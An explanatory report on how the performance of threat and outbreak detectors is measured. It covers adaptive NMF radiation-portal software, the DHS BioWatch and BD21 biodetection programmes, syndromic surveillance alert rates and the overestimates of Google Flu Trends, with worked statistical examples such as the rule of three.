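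A hypothetical detector has three energy bands. Radiation from the ground puts 60% of its counts in the low band, 30% in the middle and 10% in the high one. Radiation brought down by rain puts 20% in the low band, 50% in the middle and 30% in the high one.

| Reading | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry minute: 100 counts from the ground | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Wet minute: 100 from the ground, 40 from rain | 68 | 50 | 22 | 140 |
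| Dry minute with a radioactive source passing | 62 | 32 | 46 | 140 |
| Best match to the source reading from ground and rain alone | 56 | 56 | 28 | 140 |

A rule based on total counts could not distinguish the wet minute from the passing source, because both total 140. The NMF model reproduces the wet minute exactly, but its closest fit to the source, 70 counts of ground and 70 of rain, has far too many counts in the middle band and too few in the high one.

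Nobody has to tell the software what the shapes are. It finds them as follows:

1. An engineer chooses how many shapes to look for.
2. The software fills W and H with random positive numbers.
3. It multiplies W by H and compares the result with the recorded spectra.
4. It scales up the numbers that made the prediction too low and scales down those that made it too high. Because it only ever multiplies by positive factors, no number becomes negative.
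5. It repeats the last two steps until the match stops improving.

The software measures the match by summing WH − X log(WH) over every entry, and a lower total means a closer match. This formula suits counts of random events, for which an error of 10 matters far more when the model predicts 5 than when it predicts 5,000. Engineers usually try several numbers of shapes and choose one using a criterion that favours a close match but penalises each extra shape.

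The software described in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection* fits each new reading twice, once with the background shapes alone and once with the shape of a known source added. The alarm score is twice the improvement in fit from adding the source. Suppose the source in the example puts 5% of its counts in each of the lower bands and 90% in the high one. Then 100 counts from the ground and 40 from the source reproduce the reading exactly, and the score is about 22. The wet minute scores zero because the background shapes alone already fit it.

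### Rain, passing patients and slow change

Rain is a serious nuisance for radiation detectors because it washes the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas, out of the air and onto the ground. *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* (Bandstra, Abgrall and colleagues, 2023) tried NMF on 39 hours of data from a pole-mounted detector, including some rain. At first, both of the shapes it found mixed ground and rain, which can happen because many different pairs of W and H give almost the same product. Adding a preference for one shape whose amount stayed large and steady separated the rain cleanly into the other.

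When allowed a third shape, the software split the radiation from rain between two radioactive substances, one of which decays into the other. Nobody had programmed that split, so it is good evidence that the shapes correspond to something physical.

A rain gauge helped less than one might expect. It recorded rain for about three hours without a rise in the radiation count, and later the count rose when the gauge showed little rain. The researchers could not explain either mismatch, though a pole may have sheltered the gauge in the second case. They eventually used the gauge and the radiation data together.

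The researchers also studied seven months of readings from another detector at a road junction. A simple filter flagged 11,070 of roughly 6.2 million spectra as unusual, or about 0.2%. When they grouped the flagged spectra by shape, most groups matched common medical and industrial sources. One medical substance appeared in several groups, apparently because surrounding material had changed its spectrum in different ways. A source library built only from clean laboratory measurements could therefore be a poor match for readings taken on a real street. The smallest group probably contained only about 17 spectra, and the simpler of the two grouping methods usually missed it. Nobody stopped the vehicles to check what they carried, so these identifications rest only on matching spectra.

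Over longer periods, the background changes as the surroundings change or the detector ages. Radon can also build up in dry weather, when a layer of warm air traps it near the ground, and a model that accounts for extra radon only when it rains will get this wrong. Bandstra and colleagues' deployed system continually checked how well its model matched new data and retrained it only when the match became significantly worse. If retraining did not help, the system added another shape to the model and tried again. After that, they found, a person may have to investigate. Someone on site has to find the cause, such as roadworks or a failing component, because the software can measure only that the model no longer fits.

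The adaptive method published in 2025 goes further by retraining on a regular schedule, using recent readings that did not raise an alarm. The researchers trained it and a conventional NMF detector on data from Washington, DC, and then ran both on data from rural New Mexico. Both detectors raised many false alarms, but the adaptive one's largely stopped after it retrained. In data from a fixed detector on a rainy day, the adaptive method also raised far fewer alarms than the conventional one.

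The researchers tested detection as well as false alarms, which makes the evidence much stronger than a drop in alarms alone. At the same false alarm rate, the adaptive method detected most of the test sources from farther away than two established methods did. It did worse on sources that closely resemble the background, a trade-off the designers accepted when they reduced its response to natural radioactivity to suppress nuisance alarms. The field trial was small, with four sources and eight passes at each distance, and used search vehicles rather than portals.

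### Losing the inspections that reveal mistakes

If new software suppresses the alarm from a load of tile, the load also skips the inspection that would have confirmed its contents. The record would look the same if the software had mistaken a threat for tile. The port would have fewer alarms, shorter queues and no known misses whether or not the software was missing threats.

Retraining can then reinforce the mistake. A classifier retrained on inspection results gets new labels only for the trucks it still sends to inspection. An adaptive anomaly detector treats every reading that doesn't trigger an alarm as normal background, so a weak source that it misses once can become part of its background model. In the three-band example, the passing source scored 22, but a later identical reading would score zero if the software had adopted that source's shape as a third kind of background.

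To reduce this danger, the adaptive method's software leaves out readings from just before and after each alarm, since a source may have been present but too faint to trigger one. This protects the model only when at least one reading in the encounter raises an alarm, because the software uses alarms to identify which readings to leave out.

A broken detector also raises no alarms, which can falsely reassure officers. DHS OIG found in 2022 that CBP tracked whether its portals were available but did not always check that they could detect radiation. The portals had no built-in way to warn officers of a failure. Headquarters required officers to test them, but some ports had left the test out of their local procedures. CBP had examined 1,095 detector panels for deterioration in 2018 and had not repeated the check. DHS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but complained that the report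 ignored the programme's successes. CBP had already ordered ports to correct their procedures in January 2021.

These were failures in maintaining fixed-rule portals, but learned software would make them harder to notice. If alarms at a port drop sharply after a software update, officers will probably credit the software rather than suspect a failing panel. Continuous records of the background help to distinguish better software from a failing panel. Bae and colleagues note that portals traditionally save data only while a vehicle is present or the portal is otherwise active, and they propose a file that logs the background around the clock. An expert can often diagnose a faulty connection by glancing at such a file. RAPTER's built-in diagnostics would serve the same purpose.

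The best time to look for the software's own mistakes is before it can suppress alarms. During a silent trial like ERNIE's, officers inspect every truck that the old rule stops, and the developers count the trucks that the new software would have released. The trial can't show which threats the old rule missed, because officers never opened those trucks. To check for such misses, testers have to use known sources, injected tests and covert tests of the whole port.

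After the software goes live, the port can keep inspecting a random sample of the trucks whose alarms it suppresses. If the software cut alarms from 10,000 a year to 1,000, inspecting 300 of the 9,000 suppressed cases would take about 75 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with the 2,250 hours the software saves. If officers found no threats in those 300, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the suppressed cases, or about 90 trucks, were threats. The sample is therefore nearly useless for finding something as rare as a smuggled weapon.

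However, the sample can show whether the software identifies ordinary cargo correctly. Suppose the software released all 300 trucks because it classified their loads as tile, and officers find that 15 were carrying something else. About 5% of its releases, or some 450 trucks a year, would then be based on a wrong identification. A port could measure that rate every month and investigate if it rises. This works only if the software records a reason for each release. If an anomaly detector only scores a reading as normal, the officer has no identification to check.

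Records of how officers handle alarms are useful too. *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection* (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023) combines sensor data with operators' entries at more than 15 sites around the world to check whether the systems are working as intended. Such an analysis might reveal a site where officers dismiss alarms too quickly, but it cannot establish what an uninspected truck contained.

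An agency has to reserve staff for the sample inspections when it approves the software. If it cuts staff to match every hour saved, as a port moving from more than 60 officers to six might, it may have nobody free to open a truck that did not set off an alarm.

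## Testing a biological detector that has never met an attack

Testers cannot release a dangerous organism over a city to check its air monitors, the way they can drive a radioactive source through a portal to check its alarm. BioWatch has sampled the air in American cities since 2003 but has never been exposed to an attack, so any figure for its detection rate comes from harmless stand-ins, laboratory work or computer models. DHS had the same problem when it tried to replace BioWatch's daily filters with sensors and machine learning, and it ended that programme in 2025 without deploying it.

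### Harmless relatives on the filter

BioWatch does not use machine learning. Its laboratories use polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a fixed chemical test that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. If that stretch is on the filter, the result is positive. But related organisms share much of their DNA, so a harmless organism that lives naturally in the area can carry the same stretch as a dangerous relative, and the test can correctly detect it when there is no threat.

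Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch produced 149 mistaken detections, about one a month. GAO found that tests for two agents accounted for every result that prompted a response in those years. Most of those results came from a harmless relative of one of the agents. Repeating the same test could not have exposed the mistake, because the relative would have triggered it again. A laboratory has to test for a different stretch of DNA that the relative lacks.

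In GAO testimony to Congress, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Sherman (2024) puts the number of collectors at about 600. If that many had run throughout the 12 years, the 149 false alarms would amount to about one per 18,000 filters. That error rate is low, but every alarm was false. If BioWatch had also caught one real attack in those years, one alarm in 150 would have been real.

DHS describes the record differently. *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland* (Rasicot, 2022), written testimony by the acting head of CWMD, credited BioWatch with "zero false positives over the past decade". That decade overlaps with the period of the 149 detections by more than two years. Both statements could be true if no harmless relative turned up after the middle of 2012, or if DHS counts a positive as false only when the DNA was not on the filter. The second explanation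 seems more likely because the National Academies had counted only a few dozen positives by 2011, which suggests that many of the 149 came later, although the two counts may have used different definitions. An official deciding whether to hand out medicine needs the count that includes harmless relatives.

### Testing without a pass mark

DHS set up BioWatch in a hurry after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, adapting air-monitoring equipment made for other work. In 2015 GAO found that DHS had never set technical performance requirements for the system, which would specify the types and sizes of attack it must detect and with what probability. Without these requirements, testers can measure how the equipment performs but can't determine whether that performance is adequate.

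GAO recommended that DHS write the requirements, measure BioWatch against them and account for the uncertainties before spending money on upgrades. DHS agreed. It also argued that modelling and simulation studies supported its claim that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack. GAO replied that those studies were not designed to interpret the system's test results or to assess the system as a whole, and that none of them fully accounted for the uncertainties. The recommendation was still open in 2021.

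The best-known figure for BioWatch's value also comes from modelling. According to Rasicot, DHS modelling indicates that a BioWatch warning can reduce casualties by 75%, because people get treatment sooner. That reduction applies only to attacks that BioWatch detects. The average reduction across all attacks would be about 68% if BioWatch detected 90% of them, and 30% if it detected 40%. Both detection rates are hypothetical, because DHS has not published a real one.

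The missing requirements also hampered the first two attempts to improve on BioWatch, neither of which used machine learning. The first, Gen-3, was a laboratory in a box that would sample the air, analyse it every four to six hours and send out the results electronically. Programme officials told GAO that they had set its original sensitivity requirement to push the limits of the technology, without working out what level would protect the public. When the candidate machine fell far short, DHS lowered the requirement to match what it believed the existing BioWatch system could do. Nobody had tied that system's performance to a purpose either, so the new requirement was no better founded. DHS cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014 after an analysis failed to show enough benefit to justify the cost.

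The second attempt, Biodetection Technology Enhancement (BTE), kept the existing collectors and added triggers. A trigger shines ultraviolet light on passing particles and uses built-in rules to classify their glow as biological or not. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a similar glow, so the triggers raised many false alarms. Responders were supposed to test the air sample on the spot after each alarm. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which assessed the trial independently, found this impractical. On-the-spot testing would also have saved little time, because officials would still have waited for a laboratory result before taking any drastic step. DHS cancelled BTE in September 2018 over its cost and false alarms, so a fairly small trial kept it from buying a system that didn't work well enough.

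Critics and officials still disagreed about whether anything better existed. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel, complained in 2022 that DHS had set no clear requirements for replacement technology, HSToday reported. The commission's director, Asha George, told senators that suitable technologies already existed and that replacing BioWatch and its planned successor should come first. Rasicot testified that year that DHS had yet to find a technology that was affordable, easy to deploy widely and at least as good as BioWatch. A trial could settle the disagreement only if both sides first agreed on what counts as good performance.

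### What zero attacks can teach

A detector can miss a threat only when one is present, so however long BioWatch runs without an attack, its record is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100%. Testers have to create opportunities for a miss themselves. If the detector misses nothing in their tests, a simple calculation gives the least they can conclude from that result.

Suppose a detector misses a share m of threats, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies

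(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a detector that misses nothing in 60 trials could still have a miss rate as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, testers need about 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

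The result applies only to threats like those in the trials. If testers run ten trials with each of six materials, a perfect score puts an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate for the mixture as a whole. But each material has only ten trials, so the detector could be missing up to 26% of releases of any one of them. The trials set no limit for untested materials.

By the same arithmetic, the quiet years are much more useful as evidence about false alarms. About 600 collectors produce some 220,000 filters a year. If BioWatch really went a decade without a false positive by DHS's definition, and the filters were independent, the false positive rate was probably below about 1.4 per million filters. Quiet years also limit how common attacks can be, but only loosely. Twenty years without an attack are compatible with an annual chance of up to about 14%, or one attack every seven years, and even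 this limit assumes a constant annual chance.

### A learned alarm for city air

Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) was the first of these programmes to rely on machine learning. DHS started it in 2019, using the same kind of sensor that had caused the trouble in BTE. Instead of letting each sensor apply its built-in rules, DHS wanted to send the readings to an anomaly detector. According to GAO, the finished system would work in five steps:

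1. Sensors monitor the air continuously and pass their readings to the software, along with weather data.
2. The software raises an alarm when the readings depart from what is normal for that place.
3. The alarm switches on a collector, which catches material from the air on a filter.
4. Responders test the filter on site and take cheap precautions, such as redirecting a building's ventilation.
5. A laboratory tests the sample by PCR before officials take major steps, such as distributing medicine.

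BioWatch takes 12 to 36 hours to determine whether there is a threat after an agent reaches a collector. The longest case is 24 hours of sampling, four hours to retrieve the filter and take it to the laboratory, and eight hours of analysis. DHS expected BD21 to cut the total to between four and nine hours, mostly by removing the wait for the next scheduled collection.

The shorter time would apply only to attacks that the software detected. DHS planned to keep collecting filters every day at first, as BioWatch does. Those filters could still reveal an attack within 36 hours if the software missed it. Without them, the attack might go unnoticed until people fell ill. Daily collection also meant that the early version would save nothing on laboratory work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which compared the options for DHS in 2020, found that an outdoor system would need continuous collection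 to match BioWatch's probability of detection. It also warned that local governments might not accept the likely number of false alarms if each one set off a special collection.

Officials also kept the daily filters to check the software's results against an established method. This comparison is good for counting false alarms but gives much weaker evidence about misses. In a year without an attack, the filters would come back negative and working software should raise no alarms, but software that could not detect anything would raise none either. Even for false alarms, the filters are an imperfect check, because the laboratory tests only for particular organisms and DHS hoped the software would detect new ones too.

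### Attacks added by computer

DHS needed examples of attacks to build and test the software, so it made injected tests by adding simulated releases to recordings of ordinary outdoor air from 12 jurisdictions in 2019. Some versions of the software used unsupervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data. Others used supervised learning, with examples labelled as either background or background plus a threat. The programme split all the data into training and test sets. It tested a second algorithm on more outdoor data from a single place, and in November 2020 it began recording indoor air at two sites for a third algorithm.

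DHS called all of these anomaly detectors, but software trained on labelled threats is closer to a classifier, and the difference affects what a good test score means. Unlike an unsupervised detector, a supervised one has trained on simulated releases before the test, so it may have learned a peculiarity of the simulation that no real release would share. If the same simulation also supplied the test examples, that peculiarity would raise the detector's score.

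Test results can depend heavily on how the attack is simulated. Suppose a sensor counts about 200 glowing particles in an ordinary minute, and its software raises an alarm above 260. Testers add a simulated release that contributes 100 particles a minute, which brings the total to 300, and the software catches it every time. But if the simulation makes clouds twice as dense as real ones, a real cloud would add only 50 particles. The total would be 250, and the software would miss the real release despite having caught every simulated one.

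Injected tests are useful because the background is genuine, the testers know exactly when each threat was present, and they can measure misses and false alarms at the same threshold. They can also run thousands of trials with little effort, which makes it easy to overestimate how much evidence they have. Suppose they added 60 simulated releases to recordings from six days, ten per day, and each day's conditions determined whether the software caught all ten or none. Catching all 60 would then count as only six independent trials, and the miss rate could still be as high as 39%.

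Other tests cover some of what an injected test leaves out. DHS planned to use test chambers to see whether the software could tell threat agents from the expected background. DHS would need simulants to test the whole system in a working environment. These are harmless stand-ins for the agents and may be killed forms of the same organism.

| Test | What is real | What is artificial | What it can measure |
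|---|---|---|---|
| Injected test | The background air, as the sensor recorded it | The threat signal | How often the software catches releases like the simulated ones |
| Chamber test | The sensor and the material it meets | The surrounding air and the movement of the cloud | Whether sensor and software respond to that material |
| Release of a harmless stand-in | The place, the weather and the whole chain of equipment | The organism | How often the whole system works, for materials that behave like the stand-in |
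| Running beside daily filters | Everything, but there is no attack | Nothing | False alarms |

GAO stressed the need to test the whole chain, because components may behave differently together than they do alone. Each step also misses some releases. To use invented rates again, if the software caught 90% of releases, the collector captured enough material 95% of the time, and the laboratory identified 95% of those samples, the system would confirm only about 81% of releases. A vendor who quotes only the 90% figure leaves out losses at the collector and the laboratory.

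### Sensors, labels, seasons and new places

GAO's doubts about BD21 began with the sensors. Officials at DHS and the Department of Defense acknowledged that the devices often produced both false alarms and misses, and that the technology had not matured since BTE. Software can combine several imperfect readings into a better judgment, and adding weather data may help it recognise a day of heavy pollen. But if a harmless particle and a dangerous one produce the same readings on every instrument, the software has to raise an alarm for both or for neither. The problem remained five years later, when *CB BAA HDTRA122S0002 Call 7*, a US defence research call that closed in September 2026, sought new triggers because the usual fluorescence method was "not without flaws".

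The programme planned to compare false alarms from the sensors' built-in rules with those from the new software, using the same devices in the same environment. GAO considered this comparison necessary, but the programme would also have needed to compare detection rates in the same way.

Labelling was another concern, because each reading needs an accurate record of when and where it was taken. GAO warned that without proper organisation and labelling the machine learning tool "becomes useless". Staff at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory preferred to have experts, rather than an automated process, go through the readings. Those taken during equipment maintenance were among the readings left out. This is sensible for training, because software that treats maintenance readings as ordinary air will learn to accept abnormal ones. Leaving them out of a test, however, can make the results look too good.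 Technicians will also service the sensors in use, and the software may raise an alarm each time unless someone signals to it that maintenance is under way.

The software has to allow for seasonal changes in pollen, temperature and humidity. The outdoor recordings from the 12 jurisdictions came from 2019, so they can include each season only once and can't show how much one spring differs from another. If the training and test data come from the same spring, the software may do well on the test and then raise false alarms the following year. Testing on a later year would be a much better check, and it requires little except time.

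Background air varies as much between places as between seasons, and indoor air can differ considerably from outdoor air. The programme tagged its data by location so that it would not build the final software for one environment on background from another. But BioWatch covers more than 30 jurisdictions and DHS hoped to expand beyond them, so most places would have started with no background data of their own. The software's performance in a new city could be estimated by training it on data from 11 jurisdictions, testing it on a twelfth, and repeating until each of the 12 had been the test case. Even if it worked in all 12, the sample is so small that the software could still fail in up to 22% of similar places.

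DHS officials expected that the software would, in theory, adapt as it gathered more data and learn to ignore harmless particles. This might let it work in new places, but it carries a risk already seen in adaptive radiation software, which can come to treat a missed threat as normal background. It also complicates testing, because after a year of adapting to a city's air, the software would need another set of injected releases to show that it still reacted to them.

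### The pause and the end of BD21

By late 2020 the case for BD21 depended on an algorithm that existed only as a limited prototype. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that every option it studied would repay its cost, but all of its results assumed that DHS could develop the algorithm. Defence officials told GAO that developing one could take years, and BD21's managers agreed. DHS nevertheless kept to what the managers called an aggressive schedule. It postponed the decision to enter development by only six months, from April to October 2021, partly because work on COVID-19 had delayed the paperwork. The requirements document, which would set the acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, was still unfinished in May 2021.

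GAO asked DHS to assess the technology's maturity before each major decision, following practices that include using an independent assessment team. DHS rewrote its guide to these assessments, and GAO accepted the new version in 2022. But in March 2024, according to Sherman, DHS had still not shown that it was carrying out the assessments for BD21 before key decisions.

By then the programme had been on hold for almost two years. *Addressing Weapons of Mass Destruction and Health Security Threats to the Homeland* (2023), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, gives the date and the reason. Rasicot had begun a review of DHS's biosurveillance programmes in January 2022. In June the department's under secretary for management told BD21 to pursue only "agent-agnostic" detectors, which do not depend on a list of known organisms, and to concentrate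 on maturing the technology. The under secretary also postponed every purchasing milestone until DHS had assessed its existing and planned capabilities. Rasicot told the senators in July that the programme was on hold until DHS understood what the technology could provide, and did not cite a failed test as a reason.

Senator Rob Portman objected that without a deadline DHS could wait forever, since both technology and threats would keep changing. That is a fair criticism of an open-ended review, but buying the system before anyone had measured its performance would have repeated DHS's mistake with BioWatch. The new direction also made testing harder. A detector that is supposed to react to anything dangerous is harder to test than one designed for a list of known organisms, because testers have no complete list of threats to work through.

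DHS then stopped using the name BD21. *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (Callahan, 2024), the testimony of CWMD's next head, called BioWatch the country's only operational biodetection capability and did not mention BD21. It described a broader effort, Environmental Biological Detection, intended to improve BioWatch with technologies that were nearly ready.

BD21 ended in fiscal year 2025. A budget footnote in OpenOMB's *Research and Development*, a public copy of a White House budget office document, lists $790,673 in savings from the program's "termination" and says DHS intended to transfer the money to the Coast Guard. The footnote gives no reason or exact date, but it cites a funding law enacted in March 2025. A second notice on OpenOMB lists another $2.1 million in savings from environmental biodetection work, also for the Coast Guard. BioWatch has outlasted three attempts to improve or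 replace it, but none of them showed how well BioWatch would detect an attack.

### Questions for vendors and a prize for algorithms

DHS returned to the subject in 2026 with a request for information and a prize competition. It posted the request on 18 May, according to the contract-listing site SamSearch (2026), giving companies 18 days to reply. Besides the questions about field testing and error rates, DHS asks whether a product can detect previously unknown or engineered threats, how long it takes to get from a first detection to enough confidence to act, and how it communicates uncertainty to the people who must decide. The request covers air, water, food, animals and human health data, so it is much broader than BD21 was.

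These are good questions, especially the one about uncertainty, given GAO's criticism of BioWatch, but the answers cannot establish much. Each company has at most 20 pages to answer 32 questions, and DHS treats the replies as market research. DHS asks for error rates but not how many trials they are based on, what the background was, or whether the threats were real, simulated or simulants. Two companies could both report a miss rate of zero, one after 10 trials and the other after 3,000, and by the rule of three the second result would be far stronger evidence.

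In May 2026, DHS was also still looking for a better description of ordinary microbial life. Its contract notice, *Environmental Microbial Baseline Modeling and Data Analysis* (2026), requested models of how surroundings and time affect the mix of microbes and the accuracy of biothreat detectors. An anomaly detector needs such a baseline, and BD21 had tried to build one for airborne particles.

The competition, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), offered $999,990 in prizes and was due to run from 8 September to 14 October. Entrants had to write algorithms that find known, novel and unknown biological threats in metagenomic data, which comes from reading all the genetic material in a sample. In principle, this avoids a limit of PCR, which requires the laboratory to choose in advance a few stretches to look for. The software still has to identify which of the many organisms in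 the sample, if any, is dangerous.

The organisers of such a contest need data for which they know the right answer, so in practice they must plant the threats, either in the sample or in the data file. This makes the contest similar to the injected test. It can show which algorithms recognise the planted threats and how often they flag harmless samples, but not whether a collector in a street would have caught enough material or whether a laboratory could have analysed it in time to help anyone.

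Planted threats are also "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the organisers had to think of them even if the entrants did not know about them. The number of different threats matters more than the number of files. If the organisers made 3,000 files from 12 planted threats, an algorithm that caught them all would have passed something closer to 12 trials than 3,000. It could still miss up to 22% of similar threats, and that figure would not cover kinds of threat the organisers had not imagined.

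False alarms may be harder to score than misses. Environmental samples are full of uncatalogued organisms, so an unfamiliar organism is no sign of danger. If an algorithm flags something the test organisers did not plant, they will probably count it as a false alarm, and they will nearly always be right. In deployment, somebody would have to investigate each of these alarms without knowing whether an attack had taken place.

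A similar contest shows that even producing a usable answer can be difficult. *Translate your bio-attribution research into national security impact* (2026) announced a virtual competition with $180,000 in prizes, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first round tested whether teams could identify pathogens in complex environmental samples. DARPA published a ranking of the teams and listed several other entries as unscorable. Buyers need error rates as well as a ranking, because even the best entry may miss too much to be useful.

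Picking the best of several algorithms also inflates the winner's score. If 20 algorithms each miss 5% of threats and make independent errors, each has less than a 5% chance of detecting all 60 threats in a test, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them will. The rule of three does not apply to the winner, because it was chosen partly by luck. DHS would have to test it again on planted threats that no entrant had seen, and then on samples from collectors in daily use.

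## Checking outbreak alerts drawn from health and internet data

Flu returns every year and outbreaks of stomach illness are common, so software that monitors health data has far more real events to detect than an air sampler does. Officials can compare its alerts with actual outbreaks, and have done so in several countries, mostly for software that uses fixed statistical rules. The best-documented failure of a machine learning system is Google Flu Trends, which produced wrong estimates for well over a year before the problem became widely known.

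### How a weekly count becomes an alert

Syndromic surveillance looks for outbreaks in records of symptoms instead of confirmed diagnoses. The English service described in *Syndromic surveillance* uses data from a telephone advice line, family doctors and emergency departments. Its staff use the data to look for early signs of outbreaks and to reassure officials that nothing unusual is happening, as they did during the London 2012 Olympics.

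A simple detector calculates the expected count from recent weeks. Suppose a city recorded 96, 104, 99, 107, 93, 101, 98 and 102 emergency visits for fever over the past eight weeks. The average is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is about 4.5. A common rule sets the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations above the average, which here is about 109. A week with 112 visits would raise an alert, and a week with 106 would not.

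Suppose family doctors close for a two-day holiday and 15 of their patients go to the emergency department instead. The count rises to 115 and the software raises an alert, although no more people are ill than usual.

A change in coding lasts longer. If clerks start recording flu-like illness as fever, the weekly count of fever visits might rise by 20, to 120. The software raises alerts in the first two weeks. By the third week, those two high counts have raised the average and widened the spread enough to bring the threshold to about 125, so the alerts stop. An outbreak that sent 20 extra people to hospital each week would produce the same counts, so the software would stop raising alerts for it too.

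Requiring two high weeks in a row would prevent the holiday alert but not the one caused by coding, and it would delay detection of a real outbreak by a week. For flu, analysts usually replace the flat average with a seasonal curve fitted to earlier years, because otherwise an ordinary January would look like an outbreak.

### How many alerts lead to anything

England's software checks more than 12,000 counts every day. If each ordinary count had a 2.5% chance of crossing its threshold, as the simple rule above implies for bell-shaped data, the software would raise about 300 false alarms a day. The actual system uses a different statistical method and raises about 100 alarms a day, according to *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019).

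The study covered all 67,505 alarms recorded between August 2013 and October 2015. An analyst scores each alarm on its size and whether other data show the same rise, among other criteria, and refers the more serious ones to a consultant epidemiologist. Staff decided that 62 alarms, about one in 1,100, justified alerting public health colleagues and that another 380 needed monitoring. Events that the software had missed and analysts entered by hand made up about 0.1% of the records, roughly as many as the 62 alerts.

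Lake and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the staff's decisions. The classifier they recommended identified 32 of the 62 alerts and put eight of the other 30 in the "no action" group. If alerts and monitoring are treated as one category, it would have reduced 67,505 alarms to 864 while keeping 365 of the 442 that staff acted on.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the most informative input was whether the analyst had already referred the alarm to the consultant, so people would still have to look at the alarms first. The classifier was 99.1% accurate, while recommending no action every time would have been 99.3% accurate. The researchers also warn that the staff's decisions are not ground truth, so a classifier trained on them can learn to repeat the staff's mistakes.

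Other evaluations compared alerts with known outbreaks. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* covers a statistical detector in Germany from 2005 to early 2007. For *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, 6.4% of 781 signals matched a reported outbreak, compared with 75.5% of 2,801 signals for norovirus. Germany had 118 reported *Campylobacter* outbreaks large enough for the software to detect and 4,309 norovirus outbreaks, which probably explains much of the gap. The detector also missed 56% of the *Campylobacter* outbreaks and 41% of the norovirus ones. Some of the unmatched signals may have been real outbreaks that nobody reported.

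Smaller systems produce fewer signals, but most still prove unimportant. A system in rural China raised 40 signals in 15 months, of which five were outbreaks of chickenpox, flu or mumps, according to *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*. In Austrian reception centres for asylum seekers, 26 of 405 signals between September 2015 and February 2018 became alerts, according to *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers*.

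An alert system's positive predictive value can depend heavily on what counts as a true alert. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports a value of 75% for an electronic system in Yemen, where staff verified 1,561 of the 2,075 alerts sent in 2013. Only six of the verified alerts turned out to be outbreaks, so counting only outbreaks as true alerts would lower the value to 0.3%.

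Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, pooled studies like these and estimated that 36% of alerts are true, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 66%. Because that average combines figures as different as a later 95% for verified alerts in Yemen and 5.6% for Ebola in Sierra Leone, it is a poor guide to what any particular health department should expect.

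Missed outbreaks get less attention than false alerts. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reports that, in tests, an algorithm used in the Solomon Islands detected 11.8% of outbreaks that caused a small rise in patients and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one, with a false alert rate of 10.8%. Many researchers measure neither kind of error. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* identified 12 studies that tried to detect outbreaks or unusual activity from emergency calls and similar data, and only two gave any accuracy figures.

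### The rise and fall of Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from web searches. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Google's software compared the weekly count of each of the 50 million most common American searches from 2003 to 2007 with official figures on flu-like illness. It kept the 45 searches that matched best and used them to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to publish that share, while Google could estimate it in about a day.

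With so many candidate searches, some were bound to match flu cases by coincidence. Flu peaks in winter, and so do many unrelated activities. Google's developers removed searches about high school basketball by hand. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version of Google's detector as "part flu detector, part winter detector" and says the need to remove those searches should have been a warning.

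In spring 2009 a new flu strain caused a pandemic outside the usual season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that this was the first chance to evaluate Flu Trends in such an outbreak. Flu Trends missed the first wave. In September Google introduced a revised model, built partly on data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic, and replaced the old model's past estimates with new ones. The table compares Google's estimates of excess illness (illness above the seasonal baseline) with the official ones, using national figures from Olson and colleagues.

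| Period | Google's model | Google's excess as a share of the official excess |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original, running live | 3% |
| Spring 2009 | Revised, applied afterwards | 94% |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised, running live | 74% |
| 2012–13 season | Revised, running live | 268% |

The revised model in the second row matched the spring wave in hindsight, because its developers had used data from that wave to build it. Someone looking at the chart on Google's site in late 2009 could easily have concluded that the system had worked all along.

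In the 2012–13 season, Google's estimate was too high instead, peaking at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in the official data. By the researchers' measure, it also showed the season starting eight weeks too early and peaking three weeks too late. The weekly estimates still correlated closely with the official figures, with an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always double the true value can still have an R² of 1.

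### Why the error took so long to notice

The CDC collected its figures from doctors, so changes in how people searched did not affect them directly. Google had built its model to predict those figures, and anyone could check each estimate against them within about two weeks. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. But the problem made headlines only in February 2013, because too few people were looking at the evidence, which had been available for most of those 18 months. Stefansen (2014) explained in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google normally retrained the model once a year and evaluated it at the end of the season.

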